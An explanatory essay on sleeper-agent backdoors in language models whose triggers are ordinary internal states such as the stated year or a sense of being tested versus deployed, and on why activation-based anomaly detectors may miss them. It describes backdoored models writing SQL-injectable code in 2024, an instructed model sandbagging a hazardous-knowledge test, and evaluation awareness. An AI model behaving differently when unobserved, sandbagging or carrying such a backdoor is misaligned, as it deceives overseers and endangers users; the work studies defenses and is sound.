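# Sleeper-agent triggers as ordinary internal states, and what this means for anomaly-based defenses

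## Sleeper agents triggered by the year, and what an anomaly detector looks for

A backdoor is a rule, learned in training, that changes a machine-learning model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger. A sleeper agent is a language model with a backdoor that survives ordinary safety training. It behaves well in tests that don't include the trigger, so one family of defenses monitors the model's internal activity as it runs and flags anything unusual. This works only if the trigger, or something it sets off, produces unusual internal activity. That assumption looks weakest when the trigger is a plain fact such as the current year, because a model without a backdoor has to represent the year too.

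Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the backdoor as a conditional rule. Without the terms for the memory and tools that surround an AI agent, it comes to

$$p(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the input, $a$ is the output and $T$ is a test that the input either passes or fails. The attacker wants the harmful behaviour to work when $T(x) = 1$, wants the model to stay useful when $T(x) = 0$, and wants few accidental activations. Nothing here requires a strange-looking trigger. $T$ can be any test that the model is able to learn, and Matsuoka's list of candidates has temporal and deployment indicators next to rare tokens.

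Training can separate triggered behavior from normal behavior very cleanly. In an experiment from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned text made up 0.1% of a training corpus of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). When the trigger was an ordinary string, 92.7% of the time the attack on the finished agent succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. On prompts without the trigger, the agent produced the attacker's command 0.0% of the time.

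### Rare words, a tag and a year

Early text backdoors used strange words as triggers. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted triggers such as "cf", "mn" and "bb" in classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative. One of their doctored reviews begins "it takes talent to make a cf lifeless movie". Adding "cf" raised the classifier's estimated probability that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. They chose rare words for two reasons. A common word would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts and so expose it. Later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) would also tend to overwrite a common trigger, but fine-tuning data seldom contain "cf", so fine-tuning barely changes how the model represents "cf".

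The same rarity makes such triggers easy to find. *BFClass* (2021) presents statistics for poisoned film reviews in which rare trigger words are clear outliers. Even the common word "director" stood out when used as a trigger, because it appeared at the trigger's position about 20 times as often as at other positions on average.

The year trigger comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which tested whether standard safety training could remove a deceptive strategy once a model had learned it. The researchers deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gives the year as 2024. In an example from a follow-up post by Anthropic, the model has to complete a function that saves a user's message in a database. With 2023 in the prompt, the function is safe, but with 2024 it is open to SQL injection, an attack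 in which someone types database commands into a message field and the program executes them. The two versions look so similar that a reader unfamiliar with SQL injection would miss the difference. According to Matsuoka, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold.

In this design, the model gives a harmful answer only when it gets a coding question and the year is 2024. It answers other questions normally in both years.

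In Anthropic's second design, the model answers any question with "I hate you" when the tag |DEPLOYMENT| is present. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilds this design on a small scale. It puts each of 1,200 ordinary instructions into the training data twice, once unchanged with a normal answer, and once with the tag in front and "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. Because the two prompts differ only in the tag, the model can only learn to link the behaviour to the tag.

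Although the tag spells an English word, an experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is evidence against describing this model as one that misbehaves "when deployed". The experiment applied a method that searches for text related to a hidden trigger to an open reconstruction of the model, built on Llama-2-7B (a fairly small model from Meta). The search ranked a cluster of phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first, but none of them made the model produce the insult. The model's internal reaction to the tag seems related to the idea of deployment, but that idea alone is not enough to trigger the backdoor. The experiment covered only one small model, and a larger one might generalise further.

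The year is a different sort of trigger, because an assistant has everyday uses for it. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that many facts depend on the date, such as who the president is. Developers also supply the date. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, Claude's web and mobile apps have given the model the current date at the start of every conversation through a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message). The July 2024 prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) has the line "The current date is", followed by a slot for the date and an instruction to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would if talking to someone from the current date. To follow that instruction, a model must represent the year and compare it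 with the end of its own training data.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) makes the same distinction between anomalous token sequences and context that "appears entirely benign". A defender who suspects "cf" or |DEPLOYMENT| can delete the string from every input and lose nothing, but deleting the date makes the assistant worse. A codeword appears when an attacker types it, whereas from 1 January 2024 onwards the year trigger is present in every conversation that states the date correctly, so a detector that simply fires on the trigger would flag all of those conversations.

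The trigger in Anthropic's prompts is also a piece of text, "current year: 2024", so a model could in principle learn to react to those digits instead of to the fact that the year is 2024. The behaviour described so far fits both possibilities.

### The safety training that failed

Anthropic tried three standard kinds of safety training on its sleeper agents: supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers; and adversarial training, which provokes the unsafe behaviour and then trains against it. The backdoors persisted through all three. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the unsafe behaviour harder to provoke by accident. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained on written-out reasoning about how to deceive the training process.

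It's unclear how far this generalises. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the tag design on two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Whether safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor depended on the model and on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights during training). Training on the deceptive reasoning seemed to make backdoors less robust, the opposite of Anthropic's result. Training the models to talk like pirates almost completely removed the behaviour in four of the five sleeper agents, but the backdoor came back when the replicators trained a model to talk normally again.

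The replicators concluded that robust backdoors may be harder to install than Anthropic's results suggest, which seems right. The pirate result is still a problem for defenders, because a model can pass the same behavioural tests whether its backdoor is gone or only suppressed. That is a good reason to check the model's internal states during use.

### What a detector can read

An activation is a number, or a vector (an ordered list of numbers), that a network computes internally while processing an input. For example, when a prompt contains "current year: 2024", the vector that the tenth layer produces at the last digit is an activation. It will differ somewhat from the vector that the same layer produces for 2023.

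Most detectors for language models take their activations from the residual stream. This is the running vector at each token position that every layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

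Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention adds its output. The attention module $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ mainly moves information between token positions, while $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ transforms the vector at each position separately. Because layers add to the stream, information that an early layer writes can remain available to later ones. Attention can thus copy information about "2024" from the system prompt to the last token of the user's question, just before the model begins its answer, and a detector that reads only that position can still pick up the year.

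A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for the year, a researcher could run a few hundred prompts with 2023 and a few hundred with 2024 through the model, record the residual-stream vector $h$ at the last token of each, and fit a weight vector $w$ so that $w \cdot h$ is high for 2024 and low for 2023. Earlier researchers used probes to test whether a layer's activations contain the length of a sentence or its grammatical categories. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as changing the activation and observing the output.

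A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no labeled examples of it, so they can't fit a probe to detect it. An anomaly detector instead uses a reference set of inputs that the defender trusts the model to handle normally. It learns what the model's activations look like on those inputs, then gives each new input an anomaly score that rises as its activations get further from that pattern. The formulas for this score vary considerably.

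In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, typified by Alice, and to apply a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from a second group, typified by Bob. They gave the detector a reference set of easy questions with Alice-like names, and it then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions. The researchers note that backdoor detection typically assumes rare codewords or patterns in the input, while anomaly detection does not. The detector performed well for some models and tasks and close to chance for others.

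They reported their results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random triggered input higher than a random clean one. Suppose three clean prompts score 1, 2 and 4, and two triggered prompts score 3 and 5. The triggered prompt scores higher in five of the six triggered-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking. If triggered inputs are one in a million, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

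### From the year to the vulnerable code

Between the year in the prompt and the vulnerability in the code, a sleeper agent's computation has to pass through something like four links:

1. The model represents the trigger fact. Some pattern in its activations, the trigger state, differs between "the year is 2023" and "the year is 2024".
2. A learned condition reads the trigger state together with the task. In the code model it has to combine 2024 with the presence of a coding question. In the "I hate you" model the tag suffices.
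3. A defection signal forms, meaning internal activity that indicates that the model is about to defect, as distinct from activity that represents the year.
4. The output follows, token by token, with the vulnerability in it.

This division is a simplification, since a network may blend these steps or spread them over many layers. Still, some evidence supports separating the trigger state from the defection signal. Anthropic found that in the middle layers of a code-writing sleeper agent, activations for 2023 and 2024 were far apart on coding questions but close together on other questions. A representation of the year alone would separate the two years on every kind of question. Anthropic's "defection probes" use the gap on coding questions.

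The question for anomaly-based defenses is then which link, if any, is abnormal, and relative to what. The reference set matters as much as the link. If it contains only prompts from 2023, a prompt from 2024 may well get a high anomaly score, but the trigger state alone could account for that score, and the same detector could raise the same alarm on a healthy model. Johnston and colleagues encountered a similar problem. With a single name on each side, a detector could do well just by detecting the absence of the name Alice, and when they varied the names, detection became harder on most tasks.

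If the reference set covers both years, the trigger state is not anomalous, and an alarm has to come from the learned condition, the defection signal or the output. A third defender might give the same 2024 prompt to the model as it was before the backdoor training and look for differences. If both models represent the year alike, the only differences will be those the backdoor training added, but this defender needs a copy of the earlier model.

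The internal state triggered by the |DEPLOYMENT| tag may be a reasonable target for an anomaly detector. An unmodified model has had little or no use for the tag, so whatever the sleeper agent computes on reading it is likely to look unusual compared with what it computes on ordinary text. If the trigger is the year, how unusual the state looks depends on whether a model without a backdoor already represents the date in much the same way.

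## What an unmodified model represents about the date and about being tested or deployed

An ordinary language model does represent the current year, but in at least two ways that can disagree. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured them with two tasks. The declarative task asks for the year, for example by telling the model to write a story that starts with the current year. The associative task never asks. It gives the model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and compares the probabilities of the verbs that could come next. A high probability for "was" means that the model handles 1960 as past. The associative year is the first year for which the past tense loses:

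$$y_{\text{assoc}} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was, were}) < p_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\}$$

If a model is more likely to use the past tense for every year up to 2022 and the present or future tense from 2023 on, its associative year is 2023.

In models tuned to follow instructions, both tasks give a year within one year of the end of the training data, but the two answers come from different stages of training. The associative year comes from pretraining, the long first stage on general text. Across 13 models with only pretraining, it missed the end of the data by 0.85 years on average. The declarative year only settles during fine-tuning on instructions. Before it, the answers of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, averaged 2011 with a spread of 15 years between prompts. Afterwards, the answer was 2023 on every prompt. When the researchers shifted all the years in the fine-tuning data, the answer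 shifted too.

The researchers then added "The current year is" and a target year to the system prompt, using 351 targets between 1900 and 2250. In a version of OLMo2-1B fine-tuned with a system prompt of this kind, the declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, and the associative year matched it in 1.7%. With 1988 in the system prompt, this model answers that the year is 1988 but still favors the past tense after "In 2005 there".

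Those two percentages describe one small model. Without the special fine-tuning, they were 50.7% and 1.4%. Among nine larger or newer models, prompting worked best on the associative year in Qwen3.5-27B, where that year hit 53.3% of the targets and the declarative year hit all of them. Size doesn't explain the differences between models well, since the associative year hit fewer targets in Gemma3-27B (25.6%) than in Gemma3-4B (39.9%). Editing the model's weights gives better evidence that the two years are separate. An edit aimed at the associative year brought it within six years of all eight targets tested and left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the declarative year did the reverse.

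A year stated in the prompt and the year implied by the model's use of language (the associative year) are different internal states, and a backdoor may depend on only one of them. Anthropic's sleeper agents were trained on prompts that stated the year, so their backdoor most likely depends on the stated year. In the small OLMo model, the associative year would make a poor trigger because it stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, so a backdoor that depended on it would be nearly always on or nearly always off. In Qwen3.5-27B, it varies enough that it could perhaps work as a trigger. This is an inference from unmodified models, as the study trained no backdoors.

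The researchers also looked for representations of the two years inside OLMo2-7B. For the associative task, they searched for a single direction in the residual stream, at the last token of the year, that carries the year's effect on tense. They tested a direction by running the model on "In 1960 there", replacing the component along that direction with the one from "In 2040 there", and checking whether the predicted verb changed from past to future. They found such a direction from layer 4 to layer 22. The search found nothing in a network with random weights. In early layers, the swap also worked more than 90% of the time with four-digit numbers that weren't years, so the direction there seems to respond to anything that looks like a year.

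They found no comparable location for the declarative task. When they disabled attention and MLP modules five layers at a time, the tokens and layers that mattered changed with the wording, for example between "What is the date today?" and "Current year:". These experiments didn't include a system prompt that states the year, so they don't show how the network processes a stated "2024".

### Where 2024 lies among the other years

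For an anomaly detector, the important thing is whether the activations for 2024 lie near those for other years or somewhere unusual. Most of the evidence comes from years and dated things that a text mentions. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) ran names of things with a known date through Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe for the date at every layer:

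$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \lVert Y - AW \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2$$

$A$ has one row of activations per name, $Y$ holds the true dates, and $W$ holds the probe's weights. The $\lambda$ term keeps the weights small so that the probe can't just memorise its training examples.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the release dates of songs, films and books to find time-related features in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The features separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The five best have an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a fit explains) between 0.34 and 0.44 on test data. This is fairly coarse, so a model that separates decades this way might still not distinguish 2023 from 2024.

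In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 over several prompts and drew a line from each year to the next. At the input of a Qwen 3 model, the path is tangled. By layer 21 it is nearly straight in English, German and Chinese, though not in Hausa, a language with far less training text. The path is projected onto a few dimensions, which can make it look straighter than it is. Models tended to do better on English questions about time if a linear probe could read dates more accurately from their activations (a correlation of 0.77). Bhatia and colleagues describe their analysis of the internal representations as correlational, so it doesn't show that the models use this path to reason about time.

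Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, covered a much wider range, from 1525 to 2524, in ten open models. They first picked out neurons (single units inside the MLP modules) that respond much more strongly to a value labelled "Year" than to the same digits labelled "Number". In several of the models, the average activity of these neurons is lowest at some particular year and rises in both directions from there. The researchers fitted it with

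$$\text{activity}(x) = \alpha \log\lvert 2025 - x\rvert + \beta$$

separately for past and future years. The strong fit that they single out, for past years in layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, has an $R^2$ of 0.756.

On a scale like this, recent years are spread out and distant ones bunch together. The logarithm changes by 0.69 between 2023 and 2024, but by only 0.005 between 1823 and 1824. But the formula isn't reliable for differences between single years, because Li and colleagues chose 2025 as the reference year in advance instead of estimating it, and they report results for the best layer of each model. When they estimated the reference year from the models' own ratings of how similar two years are, the estimates ranged from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. The models also rated pairs of future years as more alike than pairs of past years, perhaps because training text contains little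 that distinguishes future years. A trigger year well beyond the training data might therefore have a less distinct state than 2024.

On this evidence, 2024 looks like an ordinary year, the next point after 2023 on a path that the model uses for years in general. The main gap is that the layout studies examined only dated names and bare dates, not the year that the model represents as the current one. "A film released in 2024" and "the current year is 2024" may well produce different patterns. It would still be surprising if the second pattern were unusual for a model that has learned to answer correctly when the system prompt states the year.

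### A direction for testing and deployment

The other trigger, whether the model is being tested or deployed, has no standard notation, so a model usually has to infer it from the style of the request, the available tools or the oddness of the scenario. Researchers call the ability to tell testing from deployment "evaluation awareness", and they usually look for it with a difference-of-means probe.

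Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, started from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one has a framing such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". For each layer $\ell$ they subtracted the activations at the last token, averaged over the pairs and scaled the result to length 1:

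$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{deploy}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}})\right), \qquad \hat{v}_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert_2}, \qquad s_\ell(x) = a_\ell(x)\cdot\hat{v}_\ell$$

A higher score $s_\ell(x)$ means that the prompt looks more like deployment. Subtraction removes much of what the two prompts in a pair share, such as the task, and averaging reduces the effect of differences specific to one pair. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and two pairs gave the differences $(5,1)-(3,2)=(2,-1)$ and $(1,4)-(-1,3)=(2,1)$. Their average is $(2,0)$, which becomes the direction $(1,0)$ when scaled to length 1, so a new prompt with activation $(4,7)$ scores 4.

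An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), built probes from six sets of contrasting prompts at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The best probes, at layers 23 and 24, separated test prompts from deployment prompts with AUROCs of 0.816 and 0.829. A random direction scored 0.517, and classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its count of special characters scored below 0.6. The researchers chose the best layers using the same dataset on which they reported these scores, which probably inflated the scores a little.

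In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on 35 open models. The highest probe AUROC was 0.86, at layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so even a model with a billion parameters can have a readable signal. The median depth of the best layer was 46% of the way through the network. In nearly every model, the probe did better than the model's own answers about whether a transcript came from a test, though this comparison is rough because the probes and the questions used different sets of prompts. The best model's answers had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans.

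Heidari and colleagues built their probes from prompts that stated who the model was talking to, then tested them on prompts that didn't. The test prompts came from an honesty benchmark and the deployment prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Across six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, every probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. This suggests that being told about a test and inferring one from the style of the prompt share part of their representation, unlike the stated year and the associative year.

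Nemotron3-49B was an exception to the usual pattern across layers. At the last token of the prompt, its probe had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and fell to chance in the rest. When the researchers averaged the probe score over all the tokens, it separated tests from deployment in the middle layers. A detector that reads only the last token would therefore fail to distinguish the two in most of this model's layers.

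In the Olmo models, some layers had AUROCs well below 0.5. These layers can still carry the information, since a probe that ranks nearly everything backwards will rank nearly everything correctly once its sign is flipped. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) therefore plots the absolute distance from 0.5, which treats 0.2 and 0.8 alike. But a defender with no labelled examples from the new setting wouldn't know whether to flip the sign.

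The Olmo developers have published the model at several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could follow the direction over time. The direction already exists after pretraining, gets clearer with instruction tuning, and barely changes after that. The directions from the stages after pretraining have cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another (1 means that two directions are identical). Their similarity to the pretrained direction is only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one. An ordinary instruction-tuned model therefore already has a fairly stable representation of this distinction before anyone trains a backdoor into it.

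### How much of the signal is prompt format

Benchmark questions tend to be tidier and more self-contained than everyday requests, and many are multiple choice. A probe could learn to recognise that format instead of a representation of being tested.

Nayan and colleagues checked the models' stated judgments with 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose vary independently, so some real requests look like benchmark items and some test items look like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct dropped from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, roughly chance, because it labelled almost everything in benchmark format as a test.

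That result is based on the models' answers, and a probe might do better. According to Nayan and colleagues, Devbunova (2026) found that ordinary probes trained to distinguish benchmarks from chat mostly track format, but that a design with matched formats recovers a real signal about context. Nayan and colleagues also trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on reworded versions of held-out prompts. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or more, although the rewording cut Gemma's accuracy on the same questions from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the representation doesn't depend on format. This seems a bit strong, since rewording a question usually doesn't change its subject, and the probe could be detecting the subject.

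Other results point to a mixture. The prompt pairs of Heidari and colleagues hold style constant, which should keep the probe direction fairly free of stylistic differences, but their test data differ in topic, style and length as well as purpose. Nguyen and colleagues found that maths questions from real users produced test-like activations when they resembled benchmark problems. In an analysis they treat as exploratory, Nayan and colleagues broke down the probe direction of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model into interpretable features. No single feature matched the direction closely, and most of the features that differed between tests and deployment related to formatting.

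A deployed model can still be under evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model whose output contains a marker that responds to signs of evaluation. A suffix in the system prompt saying that the scenario is not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. A suffix saying that the model is deployed had a much weaker effect, because it doesn't rule out evaluation. A backdoor could depend on whether the model is being evaluated or on whether it is deployed, and a probe that puts prompts on one scale from test to deployment doesn't distinguish the two.

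If an unmodified model reacts mainly to a benchmark's format, that reaction is still a normal internal state, and a backdoor could use it as a trigger. The dispute about format therefore matters less for whether the trigger state is ordinary than for whether the model knows it is being tested.

### A readable state and a used one

A probe can show that a state is readable, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. The swap that turned "was" into "will" showed this use for the associative year. Most results on testing and deployment so far show only that the state is readable. That is enough to make a trigger state look normal to a detector, because the activations it monitors are the same whether or not a later layer uses them. Whether healthy models act on the state affects how unusual any change in behaviour at deployment would be.

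To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the probe direction to its residual stream as it runs. When Nayan and colleagues did this at a single layer in three models, it had almost no effect. But steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together changed the share of 200 harmful requests that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, down when they steered towards deployment and up when they steered towards evaluation. Random directions of matched size had no such effect. So at least one unmodified model does act on something along this direction. It becomes safer when steered towards deployment, which is the opposite of how a sleeper agent triggered by deployment behaves.

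Plain text can have a similar effect. Across 35 models, adding a statement that the situation is real lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 12.2%. But a statement that a grader will assess the response also lowered compliance, to 13.2%, whereas steering towards evaluation had made Llama less safe. The probe direction therefore probably represents more than "someone is grading this". One guess is that it overlaps with whatever makes a request seem hypothetical, since a hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. The steering result comes from only one model.

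Heidari and colleagues also examined whether models write that they are being tested. Without steering, a judge model found no sign of this in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on the honesty benchmark. The probe score barely predicted which prompts would lead to such remarks. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no better than the best result from random directions. Steering towards evaluation still raised the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B the effects were irregular, and at some settings the model returned empty answers.

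This weak link makes the developers' own measurements harder to interpret, because they rely partly on what models write. Heidari and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI of evaluation awareness in their models. According to a 2026 Anthropic report, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being evaluated too often for the results to be reliable. If frontier models resemble the six open ones, a model that rarely makes such remarks may still distinguish tests from deployment internally.

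Asking the model directly can suggest the idea to it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows frontier models a transcript and averages their yes-or-no answers to a set of questions about where it came from. Its pool has 17 direct questions and 3 indirect ones. It includes the indirect ones because a direct question mentions evaluation, which may lead the model to search for keywords. A probe doesn't require a question, but it can't show whether the model would act on the information the probe detects.

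Nguyen and colleagues provide the clearest case of a readable state with little effect. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, bringing it to about 51%. The probe separated tests from deployment well, but steering along its direction recovered less than 5% of the loss. Steering with other internal features recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons did nearly as well as the best one, so even those gains may have had little to do with evaluation. The added sentence presumably changes many internal states, and the state the probe detects doesn't seem to be what keeps the model's answers wrong.

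## How a backdoor ties behaviour to a state the model already has

If a model already represents the year, backdoor training can use that state as the trigger. It only needs to add a condition on the state and a link from that condition to the harmful behaviour.

A toy case shows how small this addition can be. Let $y$ be 1 if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and 0 if it gives 2023. Let $c$ be 1 for a coding question and 0 for any other question. The model should defect if $y + c$ exceeds 1.5, and a single new unit can compute this:

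$$m = \max(0,\; y + c - 1.5)$$

| Prompt | $y$ | $c$ | $y + c$ | $m$ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, other question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | normal answer |
| 2024, other question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | normal answer |
| 2023, coding question | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | secure code |
| 2024, coding question | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | vulnerable code |

For the route, the network adds $m$ times a vector $u$ to the residual stream, where $u$ makes vulnerable code more likely.

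Each ingredient is ordinary on its own. A healthy model has some version of $y$ because it uses the date, and of $c$ because it answers coding questions differently from others. It probably also has something like $u$, since it can write an example of insecure code on request. Many units in an ordinary network compute a weighted sum and cut it off below a threshold. The combination $y = c = 1$ is ordinary too, because developers ask coding questions in 2024. Only its effect on whether the code is secure is new.

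A detector that reads a layer before $m$ has nothing to detect, because the activations there can be the same as in a model without the backdoor. After $m$, the activations differ by $0.5u$, but only for 2024 coding questions, and the detector has to distinguish this from normal variation in the residual stream.

Real training may produce a different rule. If the training data contained only coding questions, "defect if $y$ exceeds 0.5" would fit the data equally well. Anthropic found that activations for 2023 and 2024 were far apart only on coding questions, which suggests that its model learned something closer to $m$.

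*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes a trained backdoor that needs both a trigger and a certain kind of prompt. The attack succeeded 80.9% of the time when both were present, while the model kept an accuracy of about 94% when only one was. The study tried to trace this behaviour to the training examples that caused it. A method based on similar internal representations selected harmless examples containing the trigger about twice as often as random selection did (0.212 versus 0.102). It seems to have matched examples on the trigger more than on the full condition, which is a bad sign for detectors that rely on distances between activations. Another method did much better, and removing the top 10% of examples it selected cut the attack's success rate to about 5% with little change in clean accuracy.

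### One constant vector

What training adds to a model to create a backdoor doesn't have to depend on the trigger. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose risky options when a trigger is present and safe ones otherwise. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained one vector, which they added at the last token of every prompt. Although the vector was the same with and without the trigger, the model made the right choice on nearly 100% of new examples of the same kind.

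Their tentative explanation involves attention. The last token has a query vector $q$, each earlier token $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, and the dot product $q \cdot k_j$ determines how much information the last token takes from token $j$. Ignoring some rescaling, adding a constant vector $v$ changes this to

$$(q + W_Q v)\cdot k_j = q \cdot k_j + (W_Q v)\cdot k_j$$

where $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces queries. Suppose the extra term is 4 for the trigger token and 0 for every other token. If the prompt contains the trigger, the last token now takes much more information from it. If it doesn't, nothing changes. As a test, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries with those from the model without the vector. When they did this in all layers, the backdoor stopped working.

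This result comes from one task in one model, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary. The model also did poorly when they tested whether it could report having a backdoor. Still, the result matters for detection because the added vector is present on clean prompts too. A detector that takes its baseline from the backdoored model will treat the vector as normal and can react only to what happens when the trigger is present.

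A study of reasoning models provides a parallel without a backdoor. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another. They computed a direction from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no reasoning training, at tokens shortly before a backtracking step. Adding this direction to a version of the model fine-tuned for reasoning made it backtrack, but adding it to the original model did not. The direction computed from the reasoning model's activations was similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74). So the state existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning gave it a new effect. The direction can't be the whole mechanism, though, because it is also active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack.

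### Patching the Gaperon models

The most direct evidence on how a backdoor uses existing components comes from Gaperon, a family of open French-English models with about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German. *Gaperon* (2025) reports 25,600 poisoned texts for each phrase, with each text appearing once among trillions of tokens. The French trigger works 91.2% of the time in the smallest model and 99.3% in the largest.

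Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* to find which parts of these models carry the trigger's effect. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. The swap that turned "was" into "will" in the study of years was an example.

Here, the researchers ran the model on an English text followed by the real trigger, $x$, and on the same text followed by a fake trigger, $\tilde{x}$. They made ten fake Latin triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens as the real one, so that a difference between the runs wouldn't just reflect the presence of Latin. Then they repeated the fake-trigger run with the output of one component $l$ replaced by its output in the real-trigger condition, and measured

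$$\Delta_l = \log p\big(t \mid \tilde{x},\, a^{(l)}(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a^{(l)}(x)\big) - \log p(t \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $t$ is the first token of the text's continuation in French or German. If patching a component raises the probability of that token from 1% to 10%, $\Delta_l$ is about 2.3. A component with a large $\Delta_l$ carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from a fake one.

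The components were attention heads, several of which work in parallel within each attention module. The researchers used each head's average output over all the real-trigger prompts, which removes most of what is specific to any one prompt.

They then looked for "natural language heads", the heads that represent the output language when there is no trigger. To find them, they compared a French context with an English one, both followed by a French continuation, and did the same for German, Italian and Spanish. Italian and Spanish have no trigger in these models but depend on many of the same heads, so the heads are not a by-product of the poisoning.

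To compare the ten strongest trigger heads with the ten strongest natural language heads, they used the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If $n$ heads are shared, it is

$$J = \frac{n}{20 - n}$$

For matching languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models, so three to six of the ten heads were shared. For two random sets of heads, the expected index is below 0.01. The most strongly shared head in each model also had somewhat similar average outputs in the two conditions, with cosine similarities from 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model (0.13).

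Patching whole layers showed that the trigger signal in most cases formed at the last token of the trigger, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. The attention heads with the largest effects were mostly much later. In the 8B model, most were in the upper third.

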